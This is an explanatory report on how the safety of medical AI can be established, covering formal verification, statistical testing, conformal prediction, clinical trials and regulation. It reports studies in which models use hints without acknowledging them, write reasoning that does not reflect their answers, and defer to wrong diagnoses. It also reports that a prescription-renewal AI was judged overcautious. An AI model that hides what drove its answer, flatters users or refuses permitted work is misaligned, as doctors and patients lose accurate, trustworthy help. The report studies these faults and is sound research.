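When a tool reports that a property holds, the competition does not require a proof that an independent checker could confirm, though the organizers hope to require one eventually. They usually detect a false report only if another tool finds a counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude writing the code, gave none and came second.

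Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed almost every image with a known counterexample, so these results can't show whether ACT's proofs were correct.

Formal verification can also help check the programs that certify a neural network's robustness. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that an attacker could exploit errors in earlier certification programs. It presented a replacement verified in Dafny, the language the GlucOS researchers used for their insulin software.

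### What the impossibility arguments rule out

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly, and such a method would yield a quick method for every other NP-complete problem, including many logic puzzles.

One of the competition's benchmarks illustrates the connection with 100 networks, each encoding a logic puzzle with up to 100 yes-or-no unknowns, one for each input. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition of the puzzle. The second rises above 0 if any input is not 0 or 1. Finding input values that give a first output of at least 1 and a second output of 0 therefore solves the puzzle, so a method that verified every network quickly would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

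NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases. It doesn't prove that verification must take exponential time, or that the networks people train are hard cases. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* cites NP-completeness as a reason to verify a small set of rules instead of the network, and reports that a 2026 systematic review of formal methods for safety-critical machine learning reaches a similar conclusion. This is sensible advice given the sizes solvers can handle today, but NP-completeness alone doesn't establish it, and the progress on ACAS Xu suggests the practical limit will keep rising.

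A second argument appeals to Rice's theorem, which states that no single method can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property that some such functions have and others lack. The theorem limits methods that must work for every program, so it does not rule out proofs about one particular program, such as a trained network. Anthropic's proofs about 123 software libraries were possible for the same reason.

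A fixed network also has a finite number of possible inputs. GPT-2 accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different prompts. Running it on all of them would settle any precise question about its next token. No computer could run that many, but such questions are still decidable in principle. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when a model is an agent that can write programs and store notes without limit, because its computation then has no fixed length. Limiting its steps and memory would make the problem finite again.

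### The missing specification

The third obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of a correct diagnosis. The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, all physical quantities, so engineers can translate "nearby and straight ahead" into ranges of numbers. A medical history written in ordinary sentences has no such ranges.

The competition's two text filters illustrate the difficulty. One screens sentences for a medical chatbot. The benchmark's designers made variants of each sentence by changing letters, words or the whole phrasing, and used a language model to convert each variant into numbers. The filter receives 30 numbers per sentence, so the designers drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the variants. The property to verify is that the filter classifies every point in the box correctly.

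The best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, but it isn't clear what the results mean for real sentences. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence at all, so a counterexample may be harmless. A patient may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where a proof wouldn't apply. Even when a proof does apply, it covers only how the filter classifies the question, and a chatbot could still answer it wrongly.

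Even with unlimited computing power, a hospital could not verify its model's diagnoses by analyzing the model alone. It could run the model on every possible description of a patient and store the answers in a table. It could then check any precisely stated property, such as that no answer recommends more than 300 mg of a certain drug. But to check the diagnoses, it would also need the correct diagnosis for each description, which no calculation on the model can provide.

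Some descriptions have no single correct entry, because two people with exactly the same description can have different diseases. Before the nurse measured the blood pressure in both arms of the man with chest pain, his description fitted patients with a blocked artery as well as patients with a torn aorta.

The hospital could instead define the correct answer as the most probable diagnosis given the description. That standard is clear, but applying it requires data on how common each disease is among such patients. The hospital could also accept whatever a panel of experts would answer, but nobody has a formal description of how experts judge. If a second AI model stood in for the panel, the computer could prove that the two models always agree, but both could still be wrong. Simulating the patient's body wouldn't help either, because a few sentences don't contain enough information to start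 the simulation.

Some tasks, such as calculating a SOFA score, come with a definition of the correct answer, but they don't need a language model. Open-ended diagnosis has no such definition, so a proof can cover only partial requirements, such as dose limits.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

A doctor who can't verify the network might rely on the reasoning it writes. The solver checks described earlier test whether the written steps follow from one another. They don't test chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether the steps reflect what actually produced the answer. A model that had memorized 300 mg as the maximum dose for weak kidneys could still write a flawless calculation for the 80 kg patient. *Critique of impure reason* found that most research on medical language models measures only whether the answers are right, and that few studies examine how the models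 reach them.

*CASE* (2026) describes faithfulness in terms of causes. A chain of reasoning is faithful if the question influences the answer only through the written steps, and unfaithful if a shortcut leads straight from the question to the answer. Researchers can look for shortcuts by changing the question or the steps and seeing what else changes.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it in their chain of thought. The 2025 experiment, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six types of hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. Claude acknowledged the hints it used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

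A paper cited by *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, because a hint may prompt a model to examine option A more closely, and the reasons it then writes down may be the ones that determine its answer. But a reader of that chain still wouldn't know that the answer depended on the hint. In a hospital, the hint could be an earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis in the patient's file.

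*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. The models answered each question and explained their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one reasoning step at a time, ran the model again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found that only about 10% of the steps were causal by this test. Removing a step was about as likely to improve the answer as to worsen it. This could mean that the models chose their answers first and justified them afterwards, but the test can't distinguish an irrelevant step from one that another step duplicates. For example, if an explanation cites both a scan and a blood pressure difference as evidence of a torn aorta, removing either one may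 leave the diagnosis unchanged even though the model used both.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. The researchers changed clinically meaningful details in the questions. In 72.9% of cases on average, the reasoning chain did not reflect the new evidence and the answer stayed the same. The figure was 26% for Meditron-7B, but between 68% and 96% for most of the openly available and reasoning models.

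Two clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5% of the edits behind this result, so keeping it was usually reasonable. The chain's failure to reflect the change is more worrying, because a doctor reading it couldn't tell that the evidence was different. Corrupting the written steps left accuracy about the same, and asking for steps produced no better answers than asking for the answer alone, which also suggests that the models didn't need their chains.

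A model's chain of thought is probably more faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* cites theoretical work indicating that this is not enough for certain problems with many dependent steps, and that writing out intermediate steps lets the model solve more of them. On such problems, the model has to do part of the calculation in the chain. There is no such assurance when a model can answer a multiple-choice exam question from memory.

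Researchers can also look inside the network. Zhang and colleagues examined two components of GPT-2 that earlier work had identified as detecting repeated words. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one component focused on the expected word in all 60 and the other in 36. The researchers then tried to prove that each component's focus would stay the same under tiny changes to the input. They succeeded for all 60 sentences with the first component but for only one with the second. This part of their method doesn't rely on random samples. The results show that an explanation based on single inputs may fail for very similar ones, but detecting a repeated name is much simpler than explaining a diagnosis.

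### When a checked argument is enough

If an argument's premises are true and entail its conclusion, the conclusion is true, even if the argument is unfaithful because the model guessed the conclusion first and wrote the argument afterwards. This applies to Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and to benefit decisions. If the law and the recorded facts entail that an applicant is ineligible, it doesn't matter how the model reached that answer.

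This defence works less well for diagnosis, where most reasoning is defeasible and a missing fact can overturn the conclusion. An argument that the man with chest pain is having a heart attack can contain only true statements and sensible steps, yet omit the difference in blood pressure between his arms. A model that reaches an answer before writing its justification could easily leave out such a fact.

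Checking one argument also doesn't show that the next answer will be right. The model that memorized 300 mg gives the correct dose for the 80 kg patient but the wrong one for the 50 kg patient. The hospital could check every dose against the rule and withhold any that fail. Each dose it released would then match the rule for the recorded weight and kidney function, even though nobody had verified the model.

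The hospital still wouldn't know how often the model's doses would pass the check. If most answers fail, the system is of little use in an emergency. In VeriCoT's biomedical test, only about a quarter of the reasoning chains passed. The pass rate depends on the model and which patients arrive, so the hospital would have to measure it.

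## Statistical evidence from tests and clinical trials

A hospital can measure how often a model is right by running it on cases with known answers. Developers and researchers assess nearly all medical AI this way. They need someone who can judge each case, such as a panel of doctors, but not a formal definition of a correct diagnosis. Testing can't rule out all the errors that a proof would exclude.

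### How much 1,000 correct answers establish

Suppose a model makes no errors in 1,000 independent cases drawn at random from a hospital's patients. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A model with a higher error rate would make at least one error in more than 95% of such tests. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.3%.

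If a system makes no errors in n test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 error-free cases, the limit is about 0.3%, and at that rate a hospital with 50,000 cases a year could still see 150 errors. Lowering the limit to one error in 100,000 would require about 300,000 cases without an error.

The calculation fails if the cases aren't independent. If the 1,000 cases are 20 records from each of 50 patients, and the model usually gets all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong, the test may provide only as much evidence as 50 independent cases. The limit then rises to about 6%. Developers also invalidate the calculation if they correct the model's failures and test it again on the same cases.

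The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a simulation in which six models diagnosed 1,273 exam cases. Turning each case into a conversation changed accuracy by at most six percentage points. Accuracy fell markedly for all six models when the simulated patients had cognitive biases, which a test with only unbiased patients would not have shown.

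### Sets of answers with a chosen success rate

A model can also give a set of possible diagnoses and include more of them when it is unsure. Conformal prediction is a method of choosing these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version has four steps:

1. The hospital collects n cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the model.
2. For each case, it calculates a misfit score for the right diagnosis, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
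3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th score. Call it q.
4. For a new patient, the software returns every diagnosis with a misfit score of q or less.

If q is 0.85, the set contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For the man with chest pain, a model might give 70% to a blocked artery, 18% to a torn aorta and less than 10% to each other diagnosis. The set would contain the first two, so the doctor would have a reason to compare the blood pressure in the man's arms.

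The theorem behind the method requires the earlier cases and the new patient to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. If they are, the set contains the right diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. This is because the new patient's score, when ranked with the 99 others, is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, and the set contains the right diagnosis whenever the score is in one of the first 90. Ties between scores can only raise the probability.

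The theorem holds even for a poor model, although the sets may then be too large to be useful. A proof assistant could check the theorem, but not the assumption that the patients are exchangeable. That assumption can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population.

The 90% is also an average, so some groups of patients may fare much worse:

| Patients | Number | Right diagnosis in the set | Right diagnosis missing |
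|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 300 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 8,300 (92%) | 700 |
| All patients | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 1,000 |

A hospital that knows which group is at risk can calculate a separate q for that group. But if the group has fewer than nine known cases, the method can guarantee 90% only by returning every possible diagnosis.

In 2022, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues applied conformal prediction to an AI system that detects cancer in prostate biopsies. On 794 new samples from the laboratory and scanner used in training, the system made 14 errors without conformal prediction and one with it, but with it the system also flagged 22% of the samples as too uncertain to classify. It flagged 80% of the samples with unusual kinds of tissue, leaving most of them for pathologists to classify.

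### Scoring answers against doctors' criteria

Most questions that doctors ask a language model have no single right answer that a program could look up. In April 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for such questions (The Decoder, *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). It contains 525 conversations between clinicians and a model. For each one, physicians wrote a rubric (a list of criteria for a good reply), and a language model judges whether the reply meets the criteria.

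Longer replies tend to meet more criteria, so the official score subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 68.2 before this adjustment, with an average reply of 3,185 characters. The adjustment takes off about 3.5 points, which leaves 64.7. The other scores in this table come from the launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

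| Model | HealthBench Professional score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 |

OpenAI ran all these tests itself. It first reported 63.4 for Astra, then corrected the figure by 1.3 points after finding a misconfiguration. That correction is larger than the gap between the second and third models.

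A reply about chest pain could meet nine of ten criteria and still fail to mention a possible torn aorta, so a score of 64.7 does not mean that 64.7% of the replies were safe or correct. Each case's rubric resembles a small specification, but it is written in ordinary language, and the judge can misapply it.

An average score can hide large differences between tasks and specialties. In *InclusionMed* (November 2026), an evaluation of 22 models, the ten best models had a median HealthBench Professional score of 69.1 for communicating with patients but 47.0 for medical calculation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 49.5 in internal medicine and 30.0 in psychiatry.

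Rankings also depend on the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the ten models in all six specialties that *InclusionMed* compared. On PhysicianBench, in which models carry out a doctor's instructions in a simulated health record system, GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of the cases, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 59% for Gemini 4 Argon. PhysicianBench has only 100 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for Fable runs from roughly 52% to 71%, and the gap between Fable and Gemini may be due to chance.

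None of the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed* mainly tests how well models help patients and the public. Of the 338 tasks with an identifiable location, 318 concern the United States. The researchers also considered three tests of medical knowledge but dropped them because the best models already scored at least 85 out of 100.

### Comparisons with doctors

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system called CaBot with experts on difficult published cases. CaBot combines a reasoning model with a search of the medical literature. Five physicians read pairs of discussions of the same case, one by CaBot and one by the expert who had discussed it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts, and on average rated CaBot higher on all four measures of quality.

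These ratings show that CaBot writes persuasive discussions, but a persuasive discussion can still contain the wrong diagnosis. The researchers therefore also tested it on referral letters for 72 patients with rare conditions that earlier doctors had failed to diagnose. CaBot's first choice matched the reference diagnosis for 35 of them, but for 46 of the 72, the reference was only the specialists' leading hypothesis. In 26 cases where the letters didn't mention the diagnosis, CaBot's first choice was right in six. That is still impressive for such patients, but it is less than half the overall rate.

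*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to typical health questions over those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The evaluation covered 3,500 responses. OpenAI chose the questions, and the panel judged the replies without knowing whether they would have helped any patient recover sooner.

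Language models do less well at listing the diagnoses a doctor should consider before the evidence is complete. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers gave 21 models 29 standard cases, one stage at a time. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker on the list of candidates. The study used models available in 2025, so current ones may do better. A test that counts only final diagnoses could miss this weakness, which matters most when a patient like the man with chest pain has just arrived.

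### When confidence is no guide

Doctors could manage an imperfect model more easily if it were confident only when it was right. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was true of a model used in stroke care. Some patients who have a stroke caused by a burst artery in the brain lose blood supply to part of the brain days later. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists to predict which of 216 patients would develop this complication, giving them the patients' records and adding new data for days 3 and 5.

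The researchers measured how often a patient who developed the complication received a higher risk estimate than one who didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and the specialists between 0.71 and 0.76. The model met the researchers' criterion for being "non-inferior", but the criterion was lenient, since it allowed a difference of up to 0.10. When the researchers compared the model and the specialists on equally fine scales, the day 1 data no longer supported non-inferiority.

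About a quarter of the model's high-confidence predictions were wrong. Its answers were also highly consistent when the researchers repeated the questions, so a doctor could not have detected these errors from its confidence or consistency. Conformal prediction can still produce valid prediction sets from such a model, but they will often include both outcomes if the model's confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy.

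In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, the combined accuracy of five models fell to 35.5% when the prompt included a wrong diagnosis attributed to a specialist. The models were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Asking a model to reconsider doesn't help either. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of ten language models by Samsel and colleagues. After each diagnosis, the researchers asked "Are you sure?" without adding any medical information. Overall accuracy fell because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Ordinary benchmarks therefore don't test how a model performs for a doctor who routinely asks this question.

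One remedy is to reward models for expressing uncertainty. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes a scoring system that gives full points for a confident right answer, deducts the same number of points for a confident wrong one, and gives zero for "I don't know". Radiologists outscored every model in the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

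### What happens when people use the systems

A model's accuracy on its own doesn't determine how much it helps the people who use it. Randomized trials measure the benefit by assigning people by chance to use the system or do without it. Large enough groups differ little in other respects, so a clear difference in results is probably due to the system.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarizes two trials of GPT-4 with physicians. In the first, which used written cases, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. In a later trial on decisions about patient care, physicians with GPT-4 did somewhat better than those without it. Neither trial involved real patients.

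The gap was even wider for the general public. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios that ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Some participants used a chatbot, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, a lower rate than participants who didn't use them.

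The chatbots in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But even a formally checked answer can only follow from what the user typed, so a proof wouldn't have helped someone who left out the most important symptom.

In a 2025 study, Penda Health, which runs clinics in Kenya, and OpenAI compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a language model that reviewed their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Physicians who examined a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But the share of patients who reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

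Some of the strongest evidence about patients concerns AI that reads mammograms. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. They mainly compared how many cancers were found between screening rounds, since these include cancers that screening missed. In January 2026 the researchers reported 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the results showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

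False alarms were about equally common in the two groups. Screening detected more cancers in the AI group, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. Detecting more cancers is a benefit if early treatment saves lives, but some of these cancers might never have caused illness, and treating those would be harmful.

Trials can also reveal harms that don't show up in a measure of success. Di Palma and colleagues describe a randomized trial with 238 physicians that tested two AI tools for writing notes from recorded consultations. One tool reduced the time spent on notes, but the researchers also found occasional errors serious enough to matter for a patient's care.

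### Comparing trials with proofs

A trial can show that patients benefit even when nobody can write a formal specification. In the MASAI trial, researchers only had to count the cancers that doctors later found, without formally defining what a tumour looks like. If the 300 mg limit in the imaginary dosing rule were too low to treat the disease, a trial could detect that patients were getting worse, while the solver would still prove that the rule respects the limit.

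However, no trial can cover every input. If a software fault harms one patient in 100,000, a trial with 2,000 patients has a 98% chance of including nobody it harms. A proof about the software would cover such patients too, if the fault lies within the formal model. The solver had the same advantage over random testing in CIV-Bench.

All these kinds of evidence can lose their force when the model or the patients change, though in different ways:

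| Evidence | What it covers | After a change of model version | In a new patient population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a rule set | Every input of the formal model | Still holds if the software enforces the same rules | Still valid, but the rules may not suit the patients |
| Test on sampled cases | The average error rate | The hospital must repeat the test | The hospital needs a new sample |
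| Conformal prediction | The average rate at which sets contain the right answer | The hospital must recalculate q | The hospital needs new cases to recalculate q |
| Randomized trial | The average effect on patients | The effect may be different | The effect may be different |

Companies can update a commercial model without notice, so changes of version are easy to overlook. *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a widely used model's accuracy on a simple task fell from 84% to 51% in four months. It also cites a review of research on language models in radiology, in which only 21.5% of the studies gave both the model version and the date of use. A hospital can't tell whether the other studies' results apply to the model it has.

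A proof about a neural network's weights no longer applies once the weights change. A proof about separate dosing rules still holds when the model is updated, but the new version may extract a patient's body weight from the notes less accurately, and the rules would then produce the wrong dose. The hospital can repeat a benchmark overnight to look for such errors, but repeating a clinical trial takes far longer. The MASAI researchers enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and did not report the cancers found between screening rounds until 2026.

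Changes in the patient population can cause problems even when the software stays the same. Yost and colleagues warn that in cancer care, the patients for whom a decision matters most are often in small groups, such as people whose tumours share one unusual feature, and that a good overall result can hide failures in those groups. A proof doesn't reveal a poor match between rules and patients either. The imaginary dosing rule covers every weight from 1 to 250 kg, so the solver's result is equally valid on a children's ward, where a dose well below 300 mg could be an overdose. The hospital would need evidence about children to discover this.

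## What medical and aviation regulators accept as evidence

Medical regulators in the United States and the European Union rely mainly on tests and clinical evidence. A manufacturer of medical AI can add a formal proof to its application, but the rules do not require one. Aviation regulators let a proof replace certain tests.

### Software that escapes FDA review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software for diagnosis and treatment. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA (2026) explains the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it reissued on 29 January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

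- It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or sensors.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A program that applied the imaginary dosing rule and suggested a dose to a pharmacist could avoid FDA review, but a chatbot that gave the same dose directly to a patient would be a medical device. Models that write chest X-ray reports are also medical devices because they analyze images.

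Explicit rules are most useful for meeting the fourth condition, because people can read them whether or not anyone has proved anything about them. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and test results in plain language, and point out missing information about the patient. One of its examples is showing how a patient's data match the criteria in a guideline. A rule-based system can do this easily, but a doctor can't review a proof that is 600,000 lines long.

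Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for this exemption, because doctors would have no time to review its reasoning. The FDA may exempt software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it regulates software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. An assistant for emergencies, such as the case of the man with chest pain, would therefore be a device even if its explanations were good.

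### What the FDA wants manufacturers to show

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026, describes the evidence to include in an application for AI software that counts as a device. The FDA uses "verification" for any objective evidence that a product meets its stated requirements, including ordinary tests and inspections. It reserves "validation" for evidence that a product consistently serves its intended use, though AI developers often use the word for tuning a model.

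To validate an AI device, the FDA recommends that manufacturers provide:

- results on independent test data that the developers have not seen
- a study protocol with criteria for success that they set in advance
- separate results for groups of patients, hospitals and types of equipment
- evidence that users understand the device and can use it safely
- the version they tested, and how it differs from the version they will sell

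If a device advises doctors, the manufacturer may also have to compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. For medical images, this usually means a reader study, in which specialists of the same kind interpret images with and without the software.

In this guidance, the FDA does not ask for a formal proof or explain how much weight it would give one. Manufacturers may use alternative approaches that satisfy the law, so they could submit a proof as evidence that the software meets a particular requirement, but it would address little else on the list. The FDA also wants manufacturers to assess whether a model still works when its inputs change in foreseeable ways. Robustness proofs cover some input changes, but a new scanner can change an image far more than those proofs allow.

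The FDA covers model updates in separate guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which it finalized in August of that year. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A manufacturer could promise, for example, to rerun a solver on the dosing rules after every edit and repeat the clinical tests after every retraining.

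### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could kill a patient, the software belongs to class III, the highest. Manufacturers must verify and validate their software, evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting data after sale. For class III devices, they normally need a study on patients. The regulation doesn't require formal proof.

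The EU's AI Act classifies medical AI that needs such an independent assessment as high-risk. Its developers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and enable human oversight. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they set beforehand. A maximum error rate fits that wording better than a proof does, although a developer could use a proof to support a claim about robustness.

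As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 and to AI that decides who is eligible for public benefits from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the start to August 2028 at the latest for medical devices and December 2027 at the latest for public benefits.

### When a proof can replace a test in aviation

Most developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard that US and European regulators accept. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Developers have to meet the most objectives at the highest level, where a failure could cause a crash. DO-333, a supplement published in 2011, explains how they can meet some of these objectives by formal analysis.

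Suppose a requirement limits how far a program may move a control surface on the wing. Engineers would normally run the program on many ordinary and abnormal inputs, then measure how much of the code the tests had exercised. Under DO-333, they can instead prove that the program respects the limit for every input and leave out the corresponding tests, on these conditions:

- The requirement and the program have a precise mathematical meaning.
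- The method is sound.
- The engineers state and justify every assumption.
- They show that any tool they rely on in place of tests is trustworthy enough for that role.
- If they analyze the source code, they show that the result also holds for the compiled program.
- They check by other means that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code.

Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests of small program units since it developed the A380. Some tests on the real aircraft computer are still compulsory, because a proof can't establish that the hardware behaves as its model does.

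Neural networks fit this system badly because engineers following DO-178C trace each piece of code to a requirement, and nobody can do this for each weight in a network. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and test how well the model handles new data. EASA regards formal methods as one way to examine a model's stability and robustness.

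EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already explored this in 2023 with a network that predicts how long a mechanical bearing will last. They considered properties including robustness to small changes and monotonicity, meaning that signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life. These checks are useful but don't establish that a bearing will last as long as predicted.

A guest article in VentureBeat describes formal verification as "already standard" for medical device firmware and avionics. It gives no figures and cites only a remark by the chief executive of Harmonic, which develops formally verified AI. For avionics, the claim is exaggerated but has some basis, since regulators accept proofs and some manufacturers use them. For medical devices, research such as the proofs about insulin software shows that formal verification is possible but doesn't show that it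 is standard. The claim may also come from confusing the two meanings of "verification". Every manufacturer has to verify its software in the FDA's sense, but few need a mathematical proof to do it.

### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

A regulator who receives a proof, test results and a clinical trial still has to decide whether together they show that a product is safe. Yost and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the many checklists for cancer AI. A study can report everything it should and still be biased, or be unbiased but evaluate a tool that doesn't help anyone.

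An assurance case is a structured argument that addresses this problem. Its authors start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence and assumptions to each. The FDA recommended this format for infusion pumps in 2014. For an AI assistant that suggests doses of the imaginary drug, the main claim might be that it is safe enough for adults in one hospital, provided that a doctor approves each dose. The supporting claims could look like this:

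| Claim | Main evidence | Does a proof support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rules never allow more than 300 mg for patients with weak kidneys | Solver result | Yes |
| 300 mg is a suitable limit | Drug trials and pharmacists' review | No |
| The software enforces these rules on every suggested dose | Proof about the code and tests of the whole system | In part |
| The assistant extracts the right weight and kidney function from the record | Tests on sampled records | No |
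| The assistant suggests the drug only to patients who need it | Tests against doctors' judgements | No |
| Doctors notice and reject unsuitable suggestions | Study of doctors using the assistant | No |
| Patients do at least as well as under usual care | Randomized trial | No |

The table shows that the solver's contribution is narrow but valuable. The hospital would otherwise have only tests to support the first claim, and tests can miss rare combinations. The solver also lets the hospital spend more of its testing effort on the other claims.

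The assistant could be unsafe even if all seven claims were true. None of them covers drug interactions, for example, so a dangerous one could go unnoticed. The step from the smaller claims to the main one is defeasible, like most diagnoses. A solver could confirm that the claims entail the conclusion only if someone added the premise that they cover every danger.

An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A solver can't correct that assumption, so someone outside the project needs to look for missing claims.

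### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically permit this. Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, so the pilot operates without FDA approval of the AI.

Doctronic's system can renew about 190 drugs that a doctor has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases:

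1. A doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The AI issues renewals, and clinicians review them soon afterwards.
3. The AI issues renewals, and clinicians review a random sample.

To move to the next phase, Doctronic must show consistent safety in the current one. It sends the state monthly reports and rates the risk in each case where a doctor disagreed with the AI. The pilot also included a test in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave. None of the conditions the state has described involves a formal proof.

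Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed 91% of the time. In the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended it. Doctors thought the AI was overcautious in 31% of the cases it did not renew.

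That means the AI recommended about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor hesitated over about 65 of them, and the second approved about 43 of those. The 97% figure favors the AI because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had hesitated over. Nobody checked whether the first doctor had been too lenient with the other 655. The sample was also small, and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, although the state has since started an independent review.

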